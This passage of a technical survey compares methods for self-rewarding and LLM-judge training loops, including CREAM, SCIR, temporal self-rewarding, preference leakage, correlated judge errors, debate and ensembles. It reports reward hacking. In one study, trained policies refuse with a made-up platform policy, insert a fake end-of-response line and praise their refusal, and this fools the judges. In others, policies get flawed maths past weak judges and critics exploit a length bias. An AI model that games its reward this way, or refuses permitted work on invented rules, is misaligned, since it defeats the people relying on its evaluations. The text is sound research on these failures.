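Let $p=\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is again the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. This is the probability that the policy implicitly gives to the chosen answer being better. The loss on one pair is then

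$$\mathcal{L} = -\,C\log p - (1-C)\log(1-p)$$

and the strength of the update is proportional to $C-p$, where ordinary DPO has $1-p$. With $C = 0.8$, the pair behaves like this:

| Current $p$ | Push in ordinary DPO | Push in CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start of training) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart, whereas CREAM stops at 0.8 and pushes them back together if they go past it. If $C$ were 0.5, the pair would start at its target and the policy would learn nothing from it. This is what Wang, He and colleagues mean when they say the method keeps a model from becoming overconfident about answers of similar quality.

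But $C$ is a single average for the whole round, so a pair on which the two models agree gets the same target as one on which they disagree. The researchers also tried a separate rate for each prompt. After two rounds, this version scored 82.24% on average, against 83.37% for the single rate, which they attribute to noise in a rate estimated from only five answers. That explanation seems plausible. The version of CREAM that worked best therefore makes the policy more cautious about all pairs, not just the doubtful ones, by an amount that depends on how much the rankings changed since the last round.

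The paper is also unclear about the value of $C$ in the first round, which is 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another. Any value below 0.5 trains the policy toward the answer it ranked *lower*. A low value would make some sense in this round. The previous model is also the reference, so its log-ratio is always zero, and the researchers rank answers by its plain log-probability instead. The current model's reward subtracts that same log-probability, so the two rankings will tend to conflict whatever the quality of the answers.

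The method has a convergence theorem, but it covers only the basic loop without the weights. The theorem treats labeling and training as alternating steps, neither of which can raise the loss. Since the loss can't fall below zero, its values converge. But the labeling step lowers the loss by marking each pair the way the model already orders it, so the theorem holds whether the model prefers right or wrong answers. The proof also assumes that the pairs stay the same between rounds, although the model writes new answers each round.

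The experimental results are better support for the method. This table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
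| Llama-2, plain self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | – | – | – |

Plain self-rewarding here also uses the implicit reward, so it is not exactly the loop Yuan and colleagues ran. It made both models worse, and CREAM prevented this. CREAM's improvement over the starting models is much smaller than its improvement over plain self-rewarding, at 3.4 points for Llama-3 and 1.2 for Llama-2. With the help of an outside reward model and the tests' own training labels, Llama-2 reached 59.35%.

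The reversed pairs seem to matter, because only scaling down the DPO loss gave Llama-3 at most 81.32% after two rounds. A fixed $C$, chosen by trying values between 0.1 and 0.9, gave 81.29%. That is some evidence for measuring agreement instead of picking a fixed value, but the paper gives no error bars for these scores. CREAM also uses a single value of $C$ in any one round, and the search included values close to it.

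### Agreement within one model

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the prompted judge with the implicit reward of the same model. They ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B for three rounds and had both label the same pairs. On new pairs, the two disagreed 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random labels.

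They disagreed almost as often on the pairs the model had just trained on. DPO raises the implicit reward for chosen answers, so this reward should roughly reproduce the labels of those pairs. The new judge therefore apparently contradicted about half of the verdicts its predecessor had given one round earlier. This judge may have been close to guessing, which is a more mundane explanation than conflicting values. Its accuracy on RewardBench was about 50%, and the instruction-tuned version of the model scored about 60%.

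Their method, SCIR, trains the model's implicit reward and its prompted judge to agree. It starts with two unlabeled answers from the model to the same prompt. The implicit reward gives a probability $P$ that the first answer is better, and the prompted judge gives a probability $Q$, averaged over two judging prompts and both answer orders. If either gives one answer a probability above 70%, training pushes the other toward that answer. DPO then uses only the pairs on which both currently favor the same answer, and the labels can change from one training step to the next.

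When $P$ is the confident one, the loss on $Q$ is the KL divergence between them plus the entropy of $Q$, which measures how uncertain $Q$ is. The two terms simplify to

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + H(Q) = -\,Q\log P - (1-Q)\log(1-P)$$

where $P$ stays fixed. This is a straight line in $Q$. With $P$ at 0.8, the loss is 0.92 when $Q$ is 0.5, 0.50 when $Q$ is also 0.8, and 0.22 when $Q$ is 1. Training therefore doesn't stop once the two probabilities match, but continues until $Q$ is certain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues included the entropy term on purpose, because two judges that answered 50% to everything would agree perfectly and be useless. It makes SCIR nearly the opposite of CREAM, which limits how sure the policy becomes. It also means that a confident mistake in the implicit reward can become a still more confident mistake in the prompted judge.

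SCIR raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 much more than plain self-rewarding did. Over three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92% with SCIR, but only from 10.65% to 10.74% with plain self-rewarding. The instruction-tuned model went from 22.06% to 35.02% with SCIR and from 23.52% to 24.01% with plain self-rewarding. Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Mistral-7B's answers doubled in length, from 953 to 1,941 characters, even though SCIR subtracts a length penalty from the judge's scores in later rounds.

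It is harder to say how much of this comes from consistency. The researchers repeated the third round, which started from 18.49%, with parts of the method removed. The model reached 22.69% without the consistency loss and 22.43% without the agreement filter, so each part accounts for a little over a third of that round's gain.

### Rejected answers from an older model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, use earlier and later versions of the model to keep the chosen and rejected answers from becoming too alike. This happens because a policy's worst answer to a prompt improves as the policy does. When the researchers ran plain self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds, the average gap between the two answers' GPT-4o-mini scores shrank to a ninth of its original size.

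If the two texts are nearly the same, DPO's push toward one largely cancels its push away from the other. The paper puts this as a bound, in which the difference between the two gradients is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers. To keep them apart, each round of the new method takes the two from different versions of the model:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt.
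2. The current model scores all fourteen. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO on the upgraded pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

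One such round needs two training runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of plain self-rewarding. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Start | Plain, four rounds | Temporal, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99% | 3.37% | 3.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73% | 19.92% | 27.94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96% | 35.57% | 38.70% |
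| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45% | 21.53% | 34.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72% | 25.48% | 30.58% |

The gains are large for the three mid-sized models and small for the smallest and largest. Most of the benefit comes from the old rejected answers. Without the future model, Llama-3.1-8B still reached 25.73% in four rounds.

The current model still does all the scoring in this design, so nothing checks its labels. A wider gap in quality does help, because random scoring errors then reverse fewer labels. But old and new answers also differ in other ways. On AlpacaEval, the initial 8B model's answers averaged 1,324 characters, and the model's answers after one round averaged 1,820. When a second-round pair compares a new answer with an old one, the chosen answer will therefore often be the longer one, even if length does not affect the judge's scores. Any verbal habit the model picked up in the first round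 would have the same advantage.

Answers reached 2,063 characters after two rounds, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of the plain loop. Length can't account for the whole gain, because the length-controlled rate rose too. When AutoJ-13B, a separate judge model, did the scoring, the second round raised the raw win rate from 31.30% to 35.40% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 26.61% to 19.87%, so most of the apparent progress in that round probably came from longer answers.

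### Errors that every version shares

Like repeated voting, a check between versions can catch unstable labels but not a mistake that every version makes. Suppose two versions of a model label 100 pairs. On 60 of them, both pick the better answer. On 20, the worse answer is longer, and both pick it. On the other 20, the answers are close in quality, and each version in effect tosses a coin. A filter that keeps only the labels on which they agree has this effect:

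| Type of pair | Pairs before | Wrong labels before | Pairs after | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference in quality | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Worse answer is longer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Close in quality | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 90 | 25 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, but the share of labels corrupted by length also rises, from 20% to 22%. The only errors the filter removes are coin-toss errors, which would mostly have canceled out in training anyway. Weighting each pair instead of filtering would have much the same effect, since all 20 length errors would get full weight.

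CREAM's measurements resemble this example. By its second round of self-rewarding, successive models ranked 92% of pairs in the same order, but their ranking accuracy was at most 70%. Two judges that are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree on only 58% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured agreement and accuracy on different data, but successive models must share most of their errors.

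Some of this agreement comes from training, because the next model tends to repeat the labels it learned from. Wang, He and colleagues give this as a reason why $C$ will rarely come near zero. It also means that $C$ can rise without the labels improving. In CREAM, a higher $C$ weakens the regularization, so training relies more on the policy's labels after the policy has learned to repeat them.

ConsistRM, the method that Liang and colleagues used to train judges without human labels, uses a longer history of judgments. It adds the average of eight current votes to the average of all earlier labels for the same pair, with +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and takes the sign of the sum. If the current votes average −0.2 and the past labels 0.5, the label stays positive. This protects good and bad labels equally from being changed by a single round. If every earlier label favored the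 longer answer, eight votes for the shorter one would only bring the sum to zero, and the pair would earn no reward in that round.

There is nevertheless good evidence that consistent labels are often right. Across five tests for judges, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ConsistRM averaged 73.5%, compared with 72.5% when trained on true labels. Without ConsistRM's bonus for written critiques that resemble one another, the average was 72.2%. Training on a simple majority of the current votes gave 71.7%.

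Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested the accuracy of agreed labels more directly. On RewardBench, labels on which the prompted judge and the implicit reward agreed were more accurate than the labels either produced alone, both under SCIR and under plain self-rewarding. With the instruction-tuned model, their accuracy rose from round to round under SCIR and fell under plain self-rewarding. So the filter does more than make labels uniform. But pairs on which two judges agree are probably easier on average, and the researchers didn't break down the remaining errors by length or style. The agreed labels could be more accurate and also more biased, as in the example.

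*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives reason to worry about those remaining errors. It analyzed about 541,000 judgments from 21 fixed judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when shown the same comparison again (reliability of at least 0.95), but chose one position 19 and 12.5 percentage points more often, respectively, than an even split. A judge that always picked the first answer would score perfectly on this repeat test. Swapping the order of the answers would expose this particular bias. Unlike Mikhailov and colleagues, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in any of their judges, so the shared bias need not be length.

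*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) separately measures how far a judge's verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant changes and how strongly they respond when the relevant content changes. A single agreement figure mixes these two properties. Judges that scored at least 0.90 on the first measure averaged 0.945 on it but only 0.319 on the second. They tended to detect when a claim became broader but miss when it became more definite. A judge can be very stable partly because it misses differences that matter.

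Even judges built on different models can share a pattern of judgment. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did. The paper concludes that the judges were following a pattern common to models rather than human judgment. The judges still ranked the three experimental settings in the same order as the annotators, so the shared pattern didn't change the broad comparison. But a self-judging loop has to make finer distinctions, between several answers that one model wrote to the same prompt.

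These three studies test judges that nobody was training, so they don't measure how a filter changes the labels in a loop. One small comparison in *CREAM* comes closer. For the first round, *CREAM* also computed $C$ by comparing the current model's ranking with that of an outside reward model instead of the previous version's. Llama-2's average score after that round was 50.2% with the outside model and 48.8% with the previous version. For Llama-3, whose own rankings were presumably better, the choice made no real difference (81.6% against 81.7%).

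## Judges from outside the loop

An outside judge is a different model from the policy, and its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. The policy can still learn to exploit the judge's biases, but training the policy can't make those biases stronger.

A frozen copy of the starting policy has the same advantage, so the reason to use another model is that it may make different mistakes. An outside judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the policy's. If it shares the policy's misconceptions, it will accept the same wrong answers, whoever built it.

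### Judges related to the policy

Developers often train a policy on answers written by a stronger model, the teacher, and later use a strong model to judge the policy. If the teacher and the judge are the same model or closely related, the judge may favor the policy because it has picked up a familiar style. Li, Sun and colleagues measured this effect in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks.

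Let $W_a(b)$ be the win rate that judge $a$ gives student $b$. For teachers $i$ and $j$ and their students, the leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_i(i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_j(j)-A_j}{A_j}\right], \qquad A_i=\frac{W_i(i)+W_j(i)}{2}, \quad A_j=\frac{W_j(j)+W_i(j)}{2}$$

If two students are equally good, a score of 20% means each wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does.

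The score depended strongly on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. These are the averages for Mistral students in the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
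| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a later series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The indirect case is easy to miss because the judge wrote none of the student's training data. Its preferences still reached the student almost undiminished through an intermediate model. The low figure in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges, since Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro there.

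A low score doesn't always mean that a judge is impartial. The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero for both kinds of student, which could mean that neither judge favored its own students. But the score only measures differences between the judges, so it would also be close to zero if both rate similar answers highly and overrate each other's students equally.

In most of these experiments, students imitated a teacher's text. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers, and the students trained on those choices with DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. This setup is closer to a loop with an outside judge. A policy seems to pick up a judge's preferences much more slowly from the judge's choices than from its text, but the experiment covered only one round.

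The judges could rarely identify which answers came from their own students, although a small classifier identified the student correctly 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Both results suggest that familiar style affects the judges' decisions even when they cannot identify its source.

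*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in a design that did not involve shared training data. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no judge compared answers it had written. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

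Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and varied the judge, and found a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have given 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

Familiarity again accounts for much of this. The judges' average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from their own family and −1.38 for the rest, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. Controlling for predictability reduced the family coefficient by 61%, though the researchers warn against treating that figure as the share of the effect that predictability causes.

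In a training loop, as with self-preference, a judge's preference for familiar text matters more than a flat bonus for its model family, because every candidate would get that bonus. The phrasings typical of the policy are probably also typical of a closely related judge, so that judge would reinforce the policy's habits much as a self-judge does, but without the acceleration. An unrelated judge should pull the policy toward a different style, which is still a bias, but not one the policy already has.

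### Unrelated judges with the same errors

A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the policy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Models agreed more often when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often, so replacing a weak judge with a strong one may make the judge's remaining errors more like those of a strong policy.

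A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much such correlation costs. If $k$ judges have errors of equal variance and every pair has correlation $\phi$, the variance of their average error is $[1+(k-1)\phi]/k$ times that of one judge. The same reduction would take this many independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items, which 100 people had each labeled, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

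The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best single judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although identifying the best judge requires correct labels.

Choosing judges from different families barely reduced their correlation, which averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different families. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

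Ambiguity can't explain most of this result. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models shared and most people didn't. But the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two answers.

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, seem to disagree, since they call the mix of vendors the main source of a panel's reliability. In their panel, some judges favored long answers and others short ones, so averaging canceled much of the bias. This can be consistent with Kohli's finding, because averaging removes opposing biases but leaves shared ones. A developer shouldn't count on averaging to remove length bias, because most of the judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested were biased in the same direction.

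### What policies learn from an outside judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares self-judging in the first round of training with judging by an outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, which had about four times as many parameters as the model being trained. Training on Starling's scores gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.63%, compared with 27.85% for self-judging, possibly because Starling had a length bias of its own. One round with one outside model isn't enough to show which kind of judge is better, but it shows that a larger outside judge isn't always an improvement.

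Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran longer experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. Each judge then stayed frozen while three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained on its scores, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to held-out prompts.

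Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked the reward. Most got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b rose, slowly at first, then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

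Liu and colleagues read 100 of the answers behind this apparent success and found that all of them followed the same strategy. For example, when asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the trained Llama-3.1-8B model refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned this exact request.

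Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's prompt several times to warn it about the trick did not stop it from giving high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a benchmark called Arena-Hard-V2, which had played no part in training. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but a version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge reached 86.2%, again with adversarial text. The other two policies, which started from Qwen models, did less well on this benchmark, so the transfer to GPT-4.1 may depend on which trick a policy finds.

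Measuring how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before using them in training wouldn't have revealed the difference between them. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason but received written criteria for each prompt scored 89.7, slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. Policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge still failed when gpt-oss-120b judged them.

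The reasoning judges' success depended on imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell again. One explanation is that imitation gave the smaller judges gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its skill, so both overrated the same text. If so, part of the apparent success came from grading the result with the model that the training judges had imitated.

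### How the judge's skill affects the damage

A policy might exploit a judge because the judge is unskilled, or because the policy has become more capable than the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by testing 12 pairs of judge and policy. The policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved GSM8K word problems. The frozen judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. The reward was based on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No".

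Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The threshold for accepting an answer was the score that let through 80% of right answers before training. To measure how deeply a policy had fooled the judge, Wang took the share of initially rejectable wrong answers that now got through:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

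Here $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate before training. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, $h$ is 0.5. These are the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training:

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | $h$ | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
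| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

More skilled judges generally held up better. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and $h$ was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the judge's lead over the policy and $h$ was weaker, at −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). But the interval for the difference between the two correlations reached zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that skill matters more than the lead. These intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 12 combinations as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

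The judge that resisted best came from the policy's own family, while Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size did worse. At least on mathematics, choosing a judge from another family doesn't make up for choosing a less skilled one.

Even the best judge didn't make the policies measurably better at solving new problems. No combination gained more than four points at any stage of training, and some of that is chance. With correct labels as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges probably limited its improvement. With correct labels, the smaller policy showed no clear gain but stayed at about 32%, so the steep falls in the table seem to come from the judges.

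Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one that the Qwen 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A Llama judge that wasn't involved in the training rarely accepted errors that the 1.5B judge had accepted, but it sometimes accepted errors that the larger Qwen judges had accepted. A policy that trains against a good judge may therefore learn mistakes that are harder for a second judge to catch.

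This preprint has a single author, who directed the project while an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript. Each combination had only two to four runs. The judges couldn't reason before answering, so judges that can may do much better.

### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

A frozen judge falls behind as the policy improves. Debate is meant to compensate by having a second player point out flaws in each answer before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the same model acts as a generator, which solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as a critic, which sees the solution and argues that it is wrong. One of the two versions of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The judge then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight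 times. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training on both roles updates the same weights.

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge. Neither training nor the judge used the correct answers.

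Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with correctness. With a critic, that correlation stayed stable for much longer and the policy kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was similar, at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

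The critic and the policy are the same model, so the critic improves as the policy does, unlike a fixed judge. This also limits the method, because an error that the model can't detect in either role will go unchallenged. But the critic gets a higher reward when it finds a flaw, so training at least gives the model an incentive to search for flaws.

Debate also gives the judge a second text, the critique, that can mislead it. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but these also kept critics from fully explaining subtle errors. They think critics would probably learn to hack the judge by default without such restrictions. They also describe a concurrent study, on easier problems, in which debate raised accuracy but made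 reward hacking worse. Training with debate was also slower, because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems and stability required a learning rate four times lower.

### Mixing several judges

Researchers proposed combining reward models well before prompted judges became common. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, considered three rules for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that an ensemble gives one answer:

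$$\text{average: } \bar R, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i, \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted: } \bar R-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

Suppose three judges give answer A scores of 7, 7 and 7, and answer B scores of 9, 9 and 4. B ranks higher by average score, at 7.33 against 7, but A ranks higher by lowest score, at 7 against 4. A also ranks higher under the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda$ at 0.1, at 7 against 6.78.

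The worst-case rule protects against an inflated score as long as one member of the ensemble doesn't share the error. Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because two inflated scores can outweigh a correct third one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules as more effective than averaging. However, both also reject good answers that one judge underrates. When the judges are different models, the worst-case rule also needs their scores on a common scale, because otherwise the strictest judge's score will nearly always be the one used.

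None of these rules can correct errors that all the judges share, such as those Zhou's policy learned to exploit in judges from three families at once. More elaborate weighting doesn't help much. In Kohli's tests, the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the weights came from correct labels.

Apartsin and Aperstein weight each judge by its agreement with the rest of the panel, a method that needs no labels. It gives no weight to a judge that answers at random. But it would also give little weight to a judge that was right when the others shared a mistake, and that judge is the valuable one for a training loop.

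Developers can also average the self-judge with an outside judge. Take again the idealized self-judge whose reward is its own log-probability, give it weight $w$, and give weight $1-w$ to an outside judge that favors the right answer by 1. If $\ell$ is the log-odds of the right answer, each round changes it by

$$\frac{w\,\ell+(1-w)}{\beta}$$

With equal weights, the wrong answer's probability grows once it passes about 73%, as before. With only 20% of the weight on the self-judge, the threshold rises to about 98%. A small share of self-judging is therefore fairly safe if the outside judge is right. If the outside judge makes the same mistake as the policy, its term is negative and averaging speeds up the error.

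Every extra judge uses memory and computation. For this reason, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. Judges that reason use more of both. Liu and colleagues used 32 processors to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long as scoring on the same hardware, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

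The self-judge could decide most pairs and pass only its low-confidence cases to the outside judge. If those make up a fifth of the pairs, this saves 80% of the outside calls. Kohli mentions an existing evaluation method that passes a model's low-confidence cases to people, but none of the training studies described here tests the idea in a loop. It would probably work well for close calls, where errors mostly cancel anyway. However, a self-judge that favors longer answers may do so with high confidence, and then the outside judge never receives the pair. Also sending the outside judge a random sample of the high-confidence cases would at least show how often the two judges disagree on them.

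## Human labels and checkable answers as anchors

An outside judge can share the policy's mistakes, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge. An anchor is a signal that the training loop can't change, such as a human label, a known answer that the policy has to match exactly, or a unit test. Anchors can be wrong, but training the policy doesn't add to their errors.

Developers can use labels to train the judge before the first round, keep them in the training signal throughout, or hold them back to check the results. A label used in training is no longer an independent check, so developers have to divide a small supply of labels between training and checking.

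### What the first labels are worth

Yuan and colleagues used human labels only at the start, including those behind the 1,630 judging examples. These are the results on held-out human rankings:

| Measure of agreement | No judging examples | With judging examples | After two self-judged rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with every answer in the human order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% |
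| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 43.2% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.349 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.324 |

The human labels added far more than the two self-judged rounds on the first measure, but the self-judged rounds added more than twice as much as the labels on rank correlation. Ties may explain part of this difference. Without the human-labeled examples, the judge tended to give everything a 4, and it gets no credit for tied pairs if ties count as misses. The examples may have mostly taught it to use more of the scale.

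Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without any judging examples. The model often failed to give a score in the required format, and most of its scores converged on 4, which left few pairs with a winner. The two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The model still improved in each round but fell far behind the one in the main experiment. This shows that the loop needs a judge that can follow the format and tell answers apart, but it's unclear how much the human rankings contributed, because the main experiment also had 7 to 16 times as many training pairs. Repeating the main experiment with shuffled rankings would help to separate the two effects.

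The same kind of seed data helped much less in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, and training it on the judging examples raised its agreement with human rankings only from 62.81% to 63.20%. The gain may have been small because the model already knew how to use a scoring prompt, or because the learning rate was about a hundredth of the one Yuan and colleagues used. Newer models may therefore still have something to learn from such labels.

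### Agreement with people in later rounds

Labels that only start the judge can't pull it back later. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, agreement with human rankings went up and down over the four rounds, both in the main method and in the self-rewarding baseline:

| | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding baseline | 63.20% | 63.04% | 64.14% | 60.23% | 61.48% |
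| Meta-Rewarding | 63.20% | 57.73% | 66.64% | 63.35% | 62.96% |

Two results fit the researchers' explanation that training on the model's own answers moved the judge away from human text. The baseline also declined after the second round, although it never trained on its judgments. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on answers by the original Llama model kept rising between rounds two and four.

But the two tests used different reference rankings as well as different answers. The judge may have moved closer to GPT-4's preferences and further from people's, regardless of who wrote the answers. Human rankings of the model's own answers would distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers had none.

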